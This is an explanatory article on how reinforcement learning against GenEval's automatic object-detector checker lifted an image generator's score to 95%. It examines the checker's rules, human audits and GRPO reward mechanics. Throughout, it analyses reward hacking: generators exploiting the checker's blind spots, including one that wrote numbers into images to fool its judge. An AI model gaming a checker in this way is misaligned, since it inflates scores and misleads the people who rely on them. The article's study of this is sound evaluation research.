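# When rapid gains on a compositional image benchmark come from learning the automatic checker

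## Image generators, compositional prompts and automatic checkers

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that makes an image from a written description, called the prompt. Compositional benchmarks test how exactly the image follows the prompt, which might specify the number of objects, place one object to the left of another, or give each of two objects a particular colour. A benchmark run produces hundreds or thousands of images, so an automatic checker, a program built on other vision models, usually marks them as right or wrong. Since about 2023, researchers have also trained generators by reinforcement learning, which samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some researchers use the benchmark's own checker to supply the training score, and the benchmark result can then rise steeply. This rise can come from better images or from a closer fit between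 the images and the checker.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator from Stability AI, against the checker of GenEval. GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes" or "a photo of a bench left of a bear". In one training run, the generator's score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

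The 95% score shows at least that the checker now accepts nearly every image. Memorised test prompts do not explain the rise, since Liu and colleagues kept the benchmark's prompts out of the training set. But the score alone does not show that the generator now counts and arranges objects almost perfectly, because the object detector used to compute it also produced the rewards during training.

### How a generator makes an image

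Most current generators work by denoising. During training, the developers mix a real image x₀ with random noise x₁ and feed the mixture to a neural network together with a caption. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a version of this method known as flow matching, in which the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

with t running from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the image towards the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps, 40 by default for this model, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers each step.

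An image generator makes a different image from each sample of starting noise, so it has a success rate on each prompt rather than a fixed result. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used the base model, the generator before reinforcement learning, to generate 32 images for each of GenEval's position prompts. The detector marked only 16% of the images as correct, but 69% of the prompts had at least one image marked correct.

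### Why exact scenes are hard

Denoising training reduces the average error of the predicted direction over the whole picture, and that error has no separate term for the number of objects, such as giraffes. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the benchmark. The best open generator tested in the paper got 15% of position prompts right and 35% of prompts with two differently coloured objects. The typical mistakes with two colours are swapping, where the objects exchange colours, and leakage, where a colour appears on something in the background.

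Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for why image generators get the number and position of objects wrong. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, point to the architecture, which processes all parts of the picture in parallel and has no counting step. They add that captions from the web rarely describe structured scenes or high counts. In the benchmarks they survey, doubling the requested count multiplies the error by roughly 2.3 to 2.8. Other researchers, whose work is reviewed in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), blame the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, for losing the information about which object goes where.

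Layout habits matter too. Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each of 31 position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 tries. Both objects appeared in 28% of the images, and only 5% of those had the requested arrangement.

Requirements in a prompt also interfere with each other. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical generator that meets a count, a position and a "without" clause 70% of the time each. If the three were independent, it would meet all three about 34% of the time, but they put the realistic figure nearer 20%. High-fidelity images can also be incorrect. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) shows some with the wrong number of flowers, and rewording the prompt did not fix the problem.

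The strongest generators have since mastered short prompts like those in GenEval, but they still often fail on longer prompts and larger scenes. On *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which combines more requirements in each prompt, the best of eight generators got every part right for only 35.8% of prompts. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems and two open models. Their accuracy fell sharply as the requested number of objects rose, and all seven were weak above 50 objects. *DynEval* (2026) also lists counting among the hardest abilities for current generators, along with size relationships that contradict ordinary experience.

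### From human judges to automatic checkers

People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows four giraffes, but evaluating image generators this way takes many judgments. Kamath and colleagues had people judge images from eight generators on GenEval's 553 prompts, then repeated this for six of the generators with longer, rewritten prompts. With one image per prompt and three people per image, this took 23,226 judgments. In 2023, when Ghosh and colleagues argued for automatic scoring, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted over 4,000 models and repositories related to text-to-image generation.

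Reinforcement learning makes human scoring even harder. According to Zhang and Liu, the released Flow-GRPO configuration generates 1,152 images per training round. Training cannot continue until all of them have been scored. Seven rounds produce more images than Kamath and colleagues' whole study of GenEval included.

Older automatic measures could not show which of a prompt's requirements an image failed to meet. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones and ignores the prompt, while CLIPScore gives a single number for the similarity of image and text. GenEval's checker separately tests each object, count, colour and position that the prompt specifies.

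The core of that checker is an object detector, a vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "giraffe" and a confidence value. GenEval's detector learned its labels from photographs of 80 kinds of everyday object. The checker then applies simple rules, such as counting the giraffe boxes or comparing the position of the bench box with that of the bear box. If the prompt names a colour, it also passes each box to a separate classifier. In 2023 the checker's verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 83% of images. Newer checkers often replace the detector with a question-answering judge, a model that answers questions about an image, such as how many giraffes it shows.

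Checkers make mistakes in both directions. *LatentUM* (2026) shows correct images that GenEval's checker rejects, particularly crowded layouts, small objects and unusual but valid renderings. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generators while they draw, reports that the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images that the checker had marked wrong to be right. The exact share is uncertain because the auditor was also a model. Still, when a checker rejects correct images, a generator's score can rise without it producing any more correct pictures.

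### Reinforcement learning, and what changes when the checker is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied this to image generators by treating each denoising step as a decision and giving one reward for the finished picture.

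Flow-GRPO draws a group of images for the same prompt, 24 in the released version, and the checker scores them all. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a plain pass-or-fail reward and a group in which 6 of 24 images pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing image gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the network so that the steps behind the positively weighted images become more likely and the other steps less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted network. (The real GenEval reward also gives partial credit, which makes the weights less lumpy.)

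If all 24 images for a prompt fail in the same way, none scores higher than the rest, and the generator learns nothing from that prompt in that round. It can still improve on the prompt by training on others, because one network handles them all. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never got right before, and it improved on them through what it had learned from easier prompts.

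No human judges the images in this loop. The update depends only on the reward, so it strengthens any feature of an image that makes a pass more likely. Having four giraffes is one such feature, and an empty background or a pose that the detector recognises with high confidence might be others. When a checker is used only for measurement, the generator has not been adjusted to its mistakes. Once the checker supplies the reward, training favours images that pass, and some of the easiest ways to pass may depend on the checker being wrong. Its error rate from before training therefore need not hold afterwards.

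This danger is usually called reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal until performance on the true goal gets worse. Liu and colleagues reported very little reward hacking in their run, by which they meant that the reward had risen without an appreciable loss of image quality or diversity. They checked for a loss of quality with automatic measures on a separate set of prompts. This is useful evidence that the images still look good, but not that they are correct. If the detector misses one giraffe in a sharp, attractive picture of five, the picture passes as four, and a quality measure would not detect the error. The failure that matters for interpreting the 95% is exploitation of the checker, in which the score rises because of the checker's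 errors or blind spots instead of because more images are correct.

### Four outcomes behind one rise in the score

In the best case, the tuned model (the generator after reinforcement learning) gains a general skill. It puts the bench left of the bear more often, and the improvement holds for other objects, other wordings and any competent judge. Some of the Flow-GRPO gain looks like real skill. On position prompts absent from training, Zhang and Liu measured a rise from 16% to 94% in correct images, though the judge was the same detector used for the reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used human judges and 398 new prompts. On the position prompts, they found a single image from the tuned model correct for 92% of prompts, while eight images from the base model included a correct one for only 52%. A quirk of the detector is unlikely to explain that difference.

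A generator can learn a real skill that works only on prompts written like the benchmark's. GenEval's prompts follow six fixed patterns, all beginning "a photo of", and the training prompts follow the same patterns. A generator might learn to draw four giraffes when the prompt takes this form but still miscount when asked for four giraffes drinking beside a jeep. Human judges would rightly mark its benchmark images correct, so their labels cannot expose this limit, but testing with different prompts can. Bhatnagar's prompts include harder combinations and unfamiliar objects but keep GenEval's wording, so they leave open whether the skill carries over to prompts phrased differently.

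The score can also rise because the model draws correct images in a form that the checker accepts more easily. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which GenEval's detector labels a teddy bear, so the checker rejects it. Zhang and Liu found that a version trained without any penalty for moving away from the base model draws a purple animal and passes every time. A person might well accept both. Bhatnagar measured an effect of this kind with a different detector as the judge. It passed 89.7% of the tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the base model's, even though the base model's images were the best of 16 according to a question-answering model. If each model had 70 correct images in 100, the judge would pass about 63 of the tuned model's and 55 of the base model's, so their scores would differ although they were equally accurate.

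Finally, a checker can pass wrong images. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures of a given number of animals, using a vision-language model that could read text as the judge. The generator began to write the number into the picture, and one image carried the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Object detectors miss errors too. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly distorted one, and a detector-based reward gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Whether a distortion such as a bent tennis racket makes an image wrong or merely ugly depends on what the human judges are asked. In Bhatnagar's figures for Flow-GRPO, the detector judge passed a smaller share of the tuned model's wrong images (9.4%) than of the base model's (13.6%). But that detector was not used in training, so false passes specific to the detector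 used for the reward may not appear in these figures.

All four outcomes can occur together in one run, and even on one prompt. After training, a generator might draw four giraffes more often, but only when the prompt follows the familiar template. It might also space them widely enough for the detector to separate them, and occasionally draw a fifth that the checker misses. The score combines all of this into a single percentage, so proof of real skill does not rule out exploitation, or vice versa.

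## How a detector-based checker scores an image, and how often people agree

GenEval's percentage score is an average of about two thousand yes-or-no verdicts. A short program with a few fixed settings produces each verdict. Ghosh and colleagues published the settings and their reasons for choosing them, so anyone can trace an image through the program by hand and see where a correct picture would fail or a wrong one would pass.

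### The prompts and the settings

The 553 prompts fall into six tasks, each with its own sentence pattern. A script filled the patterns at random from short lists: the 80 object names of COCO (a large collection of labelled everyday photographs), the numbers two to four, four directions and ten colours. The colours exclude gray because gray objects tend to look close to black or white ones.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the image needs in order to pass |
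|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a backpack | at least one backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bird and a skateboard | at least one of each |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | exactly four handbags |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a white teddy bear | a teddy bear, classified as white |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear | both objects, far enough apart in the right direction |
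| Two colours | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave | both objects, each in its own colour |

The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on the COCO photographs. For each object it detects, it returns a labelled box, a confidence value from 0 to 1, and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The checker ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.3, the detector's default threshold. On counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tended to produce surplus low-confidence boxes when several objects of one kind appeared together. Ghosh and colleagues measured the benefit with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On counting prompts, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the kappa between the checker and people from 0.37 to 0.65.

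The checker sets an upper limit on the number of objects only in the counting task, so for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop", it passes a picture with three books and two laptops.

For position, the checker compares the centres of the two boxes and adds a safety margin. Object A counts as left of object B if

x_A < x_B − 0.1·(w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal centre of a box and w its width. The other three directions work the same way, with heights in place of widths for "above" and "below". Earlier benchmarks compared the centres without a margin. But generators often draw two objects merged or overlapping, and people do not see one of them as being to the left of the other. The factor 0.1 gave the best agreement with human judges, although it made little difference to overall scores.

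To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's mask gray. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, then compares the result with phrases for each of the ten colours, such as "a photo of a purple bear". The program takes the best match as the object's colour. On prompts with two coloured objects, these two steps together raised the program's agreement with human judges from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between one person and another.

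An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt, so an image with three of the four requested handbags fails. Ghosh and colleagues' code generates four images per prompt, 2,212 in all, and records a reason for each rejection. It averages the verdicts within each task and then averages the six task scores, so each task counts for a sixth of the total, whatever its difficulty. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early generator, already passed 97% of single-object images, so about 16 points of any modern generator's score are for drawing one named object. A generator that improves from 20% to 80% on position alone gains ten points overall.

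### Two images, from pixels to verdict

Suppose a generator responds to "a photo of four giraffes" with four giraffes in a clear row and a fifth, blurred, behind a tree. The detector might return five giraffe boxes, with hypothetical confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.62. The checker drops boxes with confidence below 0.9, so it counts four giraffes and passes the image even though it shows five.

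Now suppose the picture contains exactly four giraffes, but one is half hidden behind another and its box gets a confidence of 0.85. The checker drops that box too, counts three giraffes and rejects a correct image. The same threshold causes both mistakes, and lowering it would only trade missed objects for surplus boxes, which would make the checker reject other correct images.

An image generated for "a photo of a bench left of a bear" might be 1,024 pixels wide, with the bench's box 400 pixels wide and centred at 300, and the bear's box 300 pixels wide and centred at 700. The margin is 0.1 × (400 + 300) = 70 pixels, so the bench's centre has to be left of 700 − 70 = 630. It is, so the image passes. The program's only check that the bench looks like a bench is that the detector labels it as one with confidence above 0.3.

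The geometry works less well when one object belongs inside the outline of another. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. The table's box reaches down to its feet, so the suitcase stands inside it, and they expect the checker to reject such an image. They argue this from the rule and do not report how often it happens. The published formula allows a more exact answer. If the suitcase stands level with the table's feet, the two boxes share a bottom edge and their centres differ by half the difference in height. The suitcase then counts as below the table only if

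(h_table − h_suitcase)/2 > 0.1·(h_table + h_suitcase)

which works out to a suitcase less than two-thirds as tall as the table. A cabin bag would pass and a large trunk would fail, though both are plainly under the table. A suitcase further back, behind the front legs, sits higher in the picture and fails sooner.

### Documented errors and inferred ones

Most of the errors that researchers have found by looking at images are correct images that the checker rejected. Ghosh and colleagues described three sources of error in 2023. The detector may merge the boxes of overlapping objects of the same kind. The mask for an object with holes may include whatever shows through them, which causes errors in the colour step. Clip art and other simple drawings look too little like the photographs the detector learned from. *DynEval* reports the same problem for artistic styles in general.

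The detector can also mislabel objects in photorealistic images. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, it labelled a dining table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 generator, as a bench with a confidence of 0.86. It correctly labelled a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them, but Bagel's table was not. In another Bagel image, a toothbrush hovers above a bus as requested, and the detector labelled it a bird with a confidence of 0.43. COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, while things in the sky are often birds. Kamath and colleagues suggest that these differences from COCO probably explain the errors. That fits both examples, but they did not test it by changing the backgrounds.

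There is less evidence of wrongful passes, and much of it is inferred from the rules. One inferred case is the blurred fifth giraffe, and another comes from merged boxes. If the detector merged two of five animals into one box, the checker would count four. Ghosh and colleagues documented such merging but gave no figures for how often it lets a wrong image pass. The colour step must choose one of ten colours, and gray is not among them. It would therefore label a gray bicycle as another colour, quite possibly white or black, and the image could pass a prompt for that colour. The "bird" box in the toothbrush image had a confidence above 0.3, so that image would probably pass for "a photo of a bird above a bus".

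*DynEval* compared automatic evaluators, including GenEval, on actual images and reports that some visibly distorted or implausible pictures scored too high. Whether those scores are errors depends on the standard. Kamath and colleagues gave their annotators an example picture of two dogs, one of which has two faces. Their instructions count it as matching the prompt "two dogs" but as being of poor quality, so the checker is right to pass it by that standard.

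Part of the imbalance may arise because wrongful rejections are easier to find than wrongful passes. The program gives a reason for each rejection, such as "toothbrush not found", which people can easily check against the picture. To find a wrongful pass, they have to go through the accepted images one by one with no hint of what might be wrong.

### The human study of 2023

Ghosh and colleagues checked their program against workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 100 random prompts, they collected four images from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and four from a search of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. Five workers examined each of the 1,200 images, producing 6,000 annotations at a total cost of $3,600. The workers listed the objects they could recognise, gave their number, colours, realism and relative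 position, and then rated how well the image fitted the prompt.

The checker agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, the checker agreed with them 91% of the time. Relative to the agreement between annotators, it did best on position (82% against 80%) and worst on counting (82% against 90%).

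This was a good result for 2023, and it justified replacing a slow human study with a program, at least for generators of that period. Ghosh and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold and the position margin to maximise agreement with these same annotations, which might have inflated the result, but agreement was still 82% when they tested the settings on held-back data. A better reason for caution is that the older CLIPScore reached 80% with a separately tuned pass mark for each task, so a fair amount of the agreement must come from images that almost any measure gets right.

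The paper also contains an early sign that the checker is stricter than people. People scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57% and IF-XL at 72%, while the checker scored them at 50% and 61%. The checker seemed to undervalue IF-XL, the better generator, by more, though the comparison is rough because the human scores come from a sample of 100 prompts and the checker's from the full set.

### The re-audit of 2025

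By December 2025, the papers announcing many major image generators had reported GenEval scores, often to support a claimed improvement of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues asked whether the checker was still reliable. They used 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators released over three years, including four recent ones: Flux.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, ByteDance's Bagel, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The six generators whose training had included expanded prompts also received longer versions of the prompts, which describe the same scene in more detail.

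Three annotators judged each image, and the majority decided whether it was correct. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images. The annotators answered one question about whether the image matched the prompt and another about whether its objects were well formed. The second question was mainly meant to keep them from marking an ugly but correct picture as wrong.

| Generator | People | Checker | Gap | People, longer prompts | Checker, longer prompts | Gap |
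|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
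| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

(All figures are percentages. The gap is the human score minus the checker's, in points, calculated before rounding.)

The checker scored the oldest generator slightly too high and all the others too low. Its scores for the four recent generators were too low by an average of about 12 points on the original prompts, several times the improvements that papers had been reporting. The checker also ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first.

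Kamath and colleagues use the term benchmark drift for the way a fixed checker agrees less with human judgment as the images it scores change. They also conclude that people would consider GenEval nearly solved. With the longer prompts, human raters scored all four recent generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, and the oldest of them, Flux.1-dev, dates from August 2024. The checker scored the same generators between 79.6% and 87.2%, which made it look as if there was still plenty of room to improve.

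Differing definitions of position may explain some of the gap. Under the 2025 instructions, an object counts as "above" another if it is higher in either the flat picture or the three-dimensional scene, and a couch counts as "below" a cup photographed from overhead. The checker uses only positions in the flat picture. The Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 were also told to judge position in the flat picture, so the two human studies applied slightly different standards. This difference cannot explain the trend within the 2025 study, which used the same instructions for all eight generators.

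### Does a growing gap mean a worsening detector?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the trend to new generators producing images that look less and less like COCO photographs. The detector therefore makes mistakes on more of them, as it did with the bench and the bird. But the gap would also have grown if the detector had been equally reliable on every generator's images, because better generators produce more correct images for it to reject.

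A hypothetical checker that accepts 80% of correct images and 20% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them, would give scores close to the real checker's for four of the eight generators. People judged 42.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images correct, so the hypothetical checker would report 0.8 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 57.5 = 45.5%, and the real one reported 44.8%. For Gemini, it would report 0.8 × 93.1 + 0.2 × 6.9 = 75.9%, and the real one reported 75.4%. The two scores are also within about a point of each other for Stable Diffusion XL and Flux.1-dev. For the other four generators, the real checker's scores were three to six points higher, so if anything it was less strict with them.

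The 80% and 20% rates were chosen to fit, and other pairs would fit about as well. But they show that most of the growth in the gap can occur without the detector getting worse. A weak generator produces many wrong images, and those the detector wrongly passes offset the correct images it wrongly rejects. A strong generator produces almost no wrong images, so there are few wrongful passes to offset the rejections. Measuring how much the detector has deteriorated would require both error rates for each generator, which the overall scores don't provide.

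Assuming that both of Gemini's scores cover the same images, at least 17.7% of all the images were correct but rejected by the checker. Only 6.9% were wrong, and the scores are consistent with the checker passing all of those or none. Its acceptance rate for Gemini's correct images therefore lies between 74% and 81%, while its false-pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The audit is strong evidence that the checker is too strict with recent generators, but it provides very little evidence about how lenient the checker is with their mistakes.

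### What strictness implies for a tuned generator

Kamath and colleagues did not identify any of their eight generators as tuned against GenEval's checker, so the gap they measured between the checker and people may not apply to a generator that rose from 63% to 95% after reinforcement learning. Training against the checker rewards any image it accepts, which may make the gap shrink, vanish or reverse. The gap cannot simply be added to a tuned generator's score, since adding Gemini's 17.7 points to 95% would give an impossible total of about 113%.

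The audit shows that generators could raise their scores without producing more correct images. If the checker rejects a fifth of correct pictures in their ordinary form, a generator can score higher by drawing the same scenes in a form that the detector recognises. The 95% score is hard to explain without some of this. Among the four recent generators, the highest possible acceptance rate for correct images is for Qwen-Image with longer prompts, where the checker can have accepted at most 92% of them (87.2 out of 94.8). A generator whose pictures were all correct, but no easier for the detector than these, would score no more than 92%.

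Generators that have had no such training can score higher than this, however. *EPIC* reports that FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a newer open generator from Black Forest Labs, scored 85.0% on GenEval with one attempt per prompt. Generating 32 candidates per prompt and keeping the one that a separate vision-language model preferred raised the score to 96.4%. So a generator can satisfy this detector nearly every time without training on its verdicts, if something selects among its pictures. The chosen pictures may be correct more often, or clearer, or both. We can't tell which from the score alone, and the same is true after reinforcement learning.

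Developers have started to discount the benchmark. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on a family of image models, gives its GenEval results "for reference only" because the benchmark diverges from human preference. Its comparison table lists OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 89%, six points below the score Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached in 2025 after training on the checker, though few people would conclude that the older and much smaller model follows instructions better.

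*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damning result. Four annotators rated 500 images from recent generators on a scale from 1 to 5, and the comparison covered only objects that GenEval's detector knows. The correlation between GenEval's scores and the human ratings was −0.03, effectively zero. Taken at face value, this would make the checker useless on current images.

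This result is a reason not to use GenEval's checker outside the prompts it was built for, but it is weaker evidence about the checker's accuracy on those prompts. Pramanik and colleagues split the images evenly over five categories, and two of these, shape and texture, have no counterpart among GenEval's six tasks. Their own checker reached a correlation of only 0.22, or 0.10 when they used the unrounded averages of the human ratings, which suggests that the ratings were hard for any program to predict. A yes-or-no verdict also correlates poorly with a five-point scale when most images are roughly right.

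### An audit of rejected images by another model

*EPIC* generates an image with FLUX.2-Klein-9B, checks each requirement with its own set of vision tools, and edits or redraws the image when something is missing. The resulting images scored 90.0% on GenEval. GPT-5.5 examined only the 227 images marked wrong and accepted 190 of them (83.7%).

GPT-5.5 accepted most of the images the checker had rejected in every task: all 16 for two objects, all three for single objects, 32 of 36 for position, 35 of 41 for counting, 75 of 90 for two colours and 29 of 41 for single colours, the lowest rate. The checker's recorded reasons make many of these disagreements easy to understand. It counted three microwaves in an image that GPT-5.5 accepted as showing four, and it failed to detect a baseball bat, a carrot and a stop sign in images that GPT-5.5 accepted as containing them. Some of the colour disagreements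 are less clear-cut. In one, the checker classified an apple as pink when the prompt asked for red, and people might well disagree about that too.

If GPT-5.5 was right every time and every image the checker accepted was correct, the true score would have been about 98% instead of 90%. Both conditions are doubtful. The audit did not test the second, because it covered only rejections. Such an audit can raise a score but never lower it, and it can't measure the false-pass rate. The 83.7% figure is the share of rejections that GPT-5.5 considered mistaken, not the share of correct images that the checker rejects, and it would be high for any generator that rarely gets a prompt wrong.

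The first condition depends on how far one trusts a model as a judge. When three people look at an image, their disagreements show which cases are hard, and two of them can outvote one who makes a mistake. A single model gives one opinion, and if it misreads a certain kind of picture, it may misread all of them in the same way. Kamath and colleagues compared question-answering judges with people on their newer benchmark and found large errors in both directions. For actions such as "chasing", a judge built on the open model Qwen3-VL gave the four recent generators an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%. For whole prompts, the same judge gave Gemini 44.6% and people gave it 31.0%, although some of that difference comes from the judge's use of probabilities instead of plain verdicts. They also warn that companies change or withdraw closed models, which makes such audits hard to repeat.

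GPT-5.5's verdicts agree with the human study on the main point, that the checker rejects many correct images from recent generators. This conclusion is fairly secure because two quite different judges reached it on different generators. Reviewing only the rejected images would reveal much less about a generator tuned on the checker. If that generator scores 95%, the checker rejects only one image in twenty, and any images that pass because of the detector's mistakes are among the other nineteen, which go unreviewed.

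## How reinforcement learning raised the score from 63% to 95%

Liu and colleagues published Flow-GRPO, the method behind the 95% score, in May 2025. They built it on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that other researchers had developed for language models. Each training round uses 48 prompts, with a group of 24 images for each. Training uses a common technique called LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights, here to favour high-reward images.

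### The reward rules

GenEval's own verdict on an image is pass or fail, but the training reward also gives credit for coming close. On counting prompts it is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number of objects the prompt asks for and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 1 − |3 − 4|/4 = 0.75. Five giraffes also earn 0.75, two earn 0.5, and an empty field earns nothing.

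N_gen is the detector's count, so the detector's mistakes directly affect the reward. The correct picture with a half-hidden giraffe, described earlier, gets a reward of 0.75, while the incorrect one with a blurred fifth giraffe gets the full 1.

For position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for showing the right number of each object and the rest if the position or colour is also right. Given the prompt "a photo of a bench left of a bear", an image of a bench to the right of a bear therefore earns more than an image of a bench alone, even though both fail. This partial credit lets the generator learn from a group in which every image fails, as long as some images earn more than others.

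### From rewards to advantages

The program turns the rewards into the group-relative weights described earlier, which are called advantages:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here R_i is the reward of image i, G is the number of images in the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a group has only four images for the prompt "a photo of four giraffes", and the detector counts four, three, two and six giraffes.

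| Giraffes detected | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.31 | +1.51 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.19 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.19 | −0.90 |

(The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.21.)

The picture with three giraffes gets a small positive advantage although it is wrong, because the group did worse on average. Later in training, the other three images might all show four giraffes. The rewards would then be 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the same three-giraffe picture would get an advantage of −1.73. Older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026, *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*).

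Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the checker's mistakes once the generator is nearly always right. Suppose all 24 images in a group correctly show four giraffes, but the detector misses one giraffe in one of them. That image earns 0.75 while the others earn 1, and the formula gives it an advantage of −4.8, about three times the size of the largest in the table. Late in training, some of the strongest corrections could therefore come from such mistakes, which would push the generator towards pictures whose objects the detector easily recognises.

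This follows from the formula, not from a measurement, and high scores don't depend on it. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left out the division because it biases training towards very easy and very hard prompts. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Both still reached at least 95%.

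### Why the sampler had to become random

GRPO requires a varied group of outputs and the probability of each choice the model made. A language model provides both because it picks each word at random from a list of probabilities. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally makes no random choices after the starting noise. It follows the predicted direction exactly, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Calculating the probabilities GRPO needs also takes a lot of computation with a deterministic sampler.

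During training, Liu and colleagues therefore used a sampler with randomness in every step:

x_(t−Δt) = x_t − [v + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v)]·Δt + σ_t·√Δt·z

In this formula, v is the direction the network predicts, Δt is the size of the step, z is fresh random noise, and σ_t sets how much of that noise to add. If σ_t is zero, only the ordinary step x_t − v·Δt remains. The expression x_t + (1 − t)·v is the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture. So each step removes slightly more noise than usual and then adds new noise.

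When the steps are very small, the two changes balance, and the generator produces the same range of pictures as before, but through random steps. Each step is now drawn from a bell curve centred on the network's proposal, so its probability has a simple formula.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on drawing legible text, too little randomness slowed learning, and far too much ruined the images and made training fail. They also cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. They still used 40 steps, with no added noise, to generate the test images.

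The detector therefore scores rougher images in training than in the test. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, showed that when the steps are few and large, each one leaves more noise than it should, which makes the training images visibly grainy. With their corrected sampler, the model learned faster on GenEval but ended at about the same score.

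The 95% score can't depend on a noise pattern that fools the detector only in grainy training images, because the test images are clean. It could still depend on features that appear in both sets of images, such as the spacing of objects.

### The clipped update

For each step behind an image, the program calculates the ratio

ρ = (probability under the adjusted network) / (probability under the network that drew the image)

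The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the program adjusts the network. For each step, the program tries to maximise

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. For the image with an advantage of +1.51, the result improves as its steps become more likely, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. After that there is nothing more to gain. For the images with −0.90, the incentive to make their steps less likely ends at 1 − ε. The purpose is to stop a single batch of images from changing the network too much. A separate KL penalty charges the network for moving away from the base model.

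Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the clipping works on only one side. They used the Flow-GRPO setting of ε = 0.0001, which allows a change of a hundredth of a percent before clipping starts. But with bell-curve probabilities, the average of log ρ is

−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ_t²·Δt)

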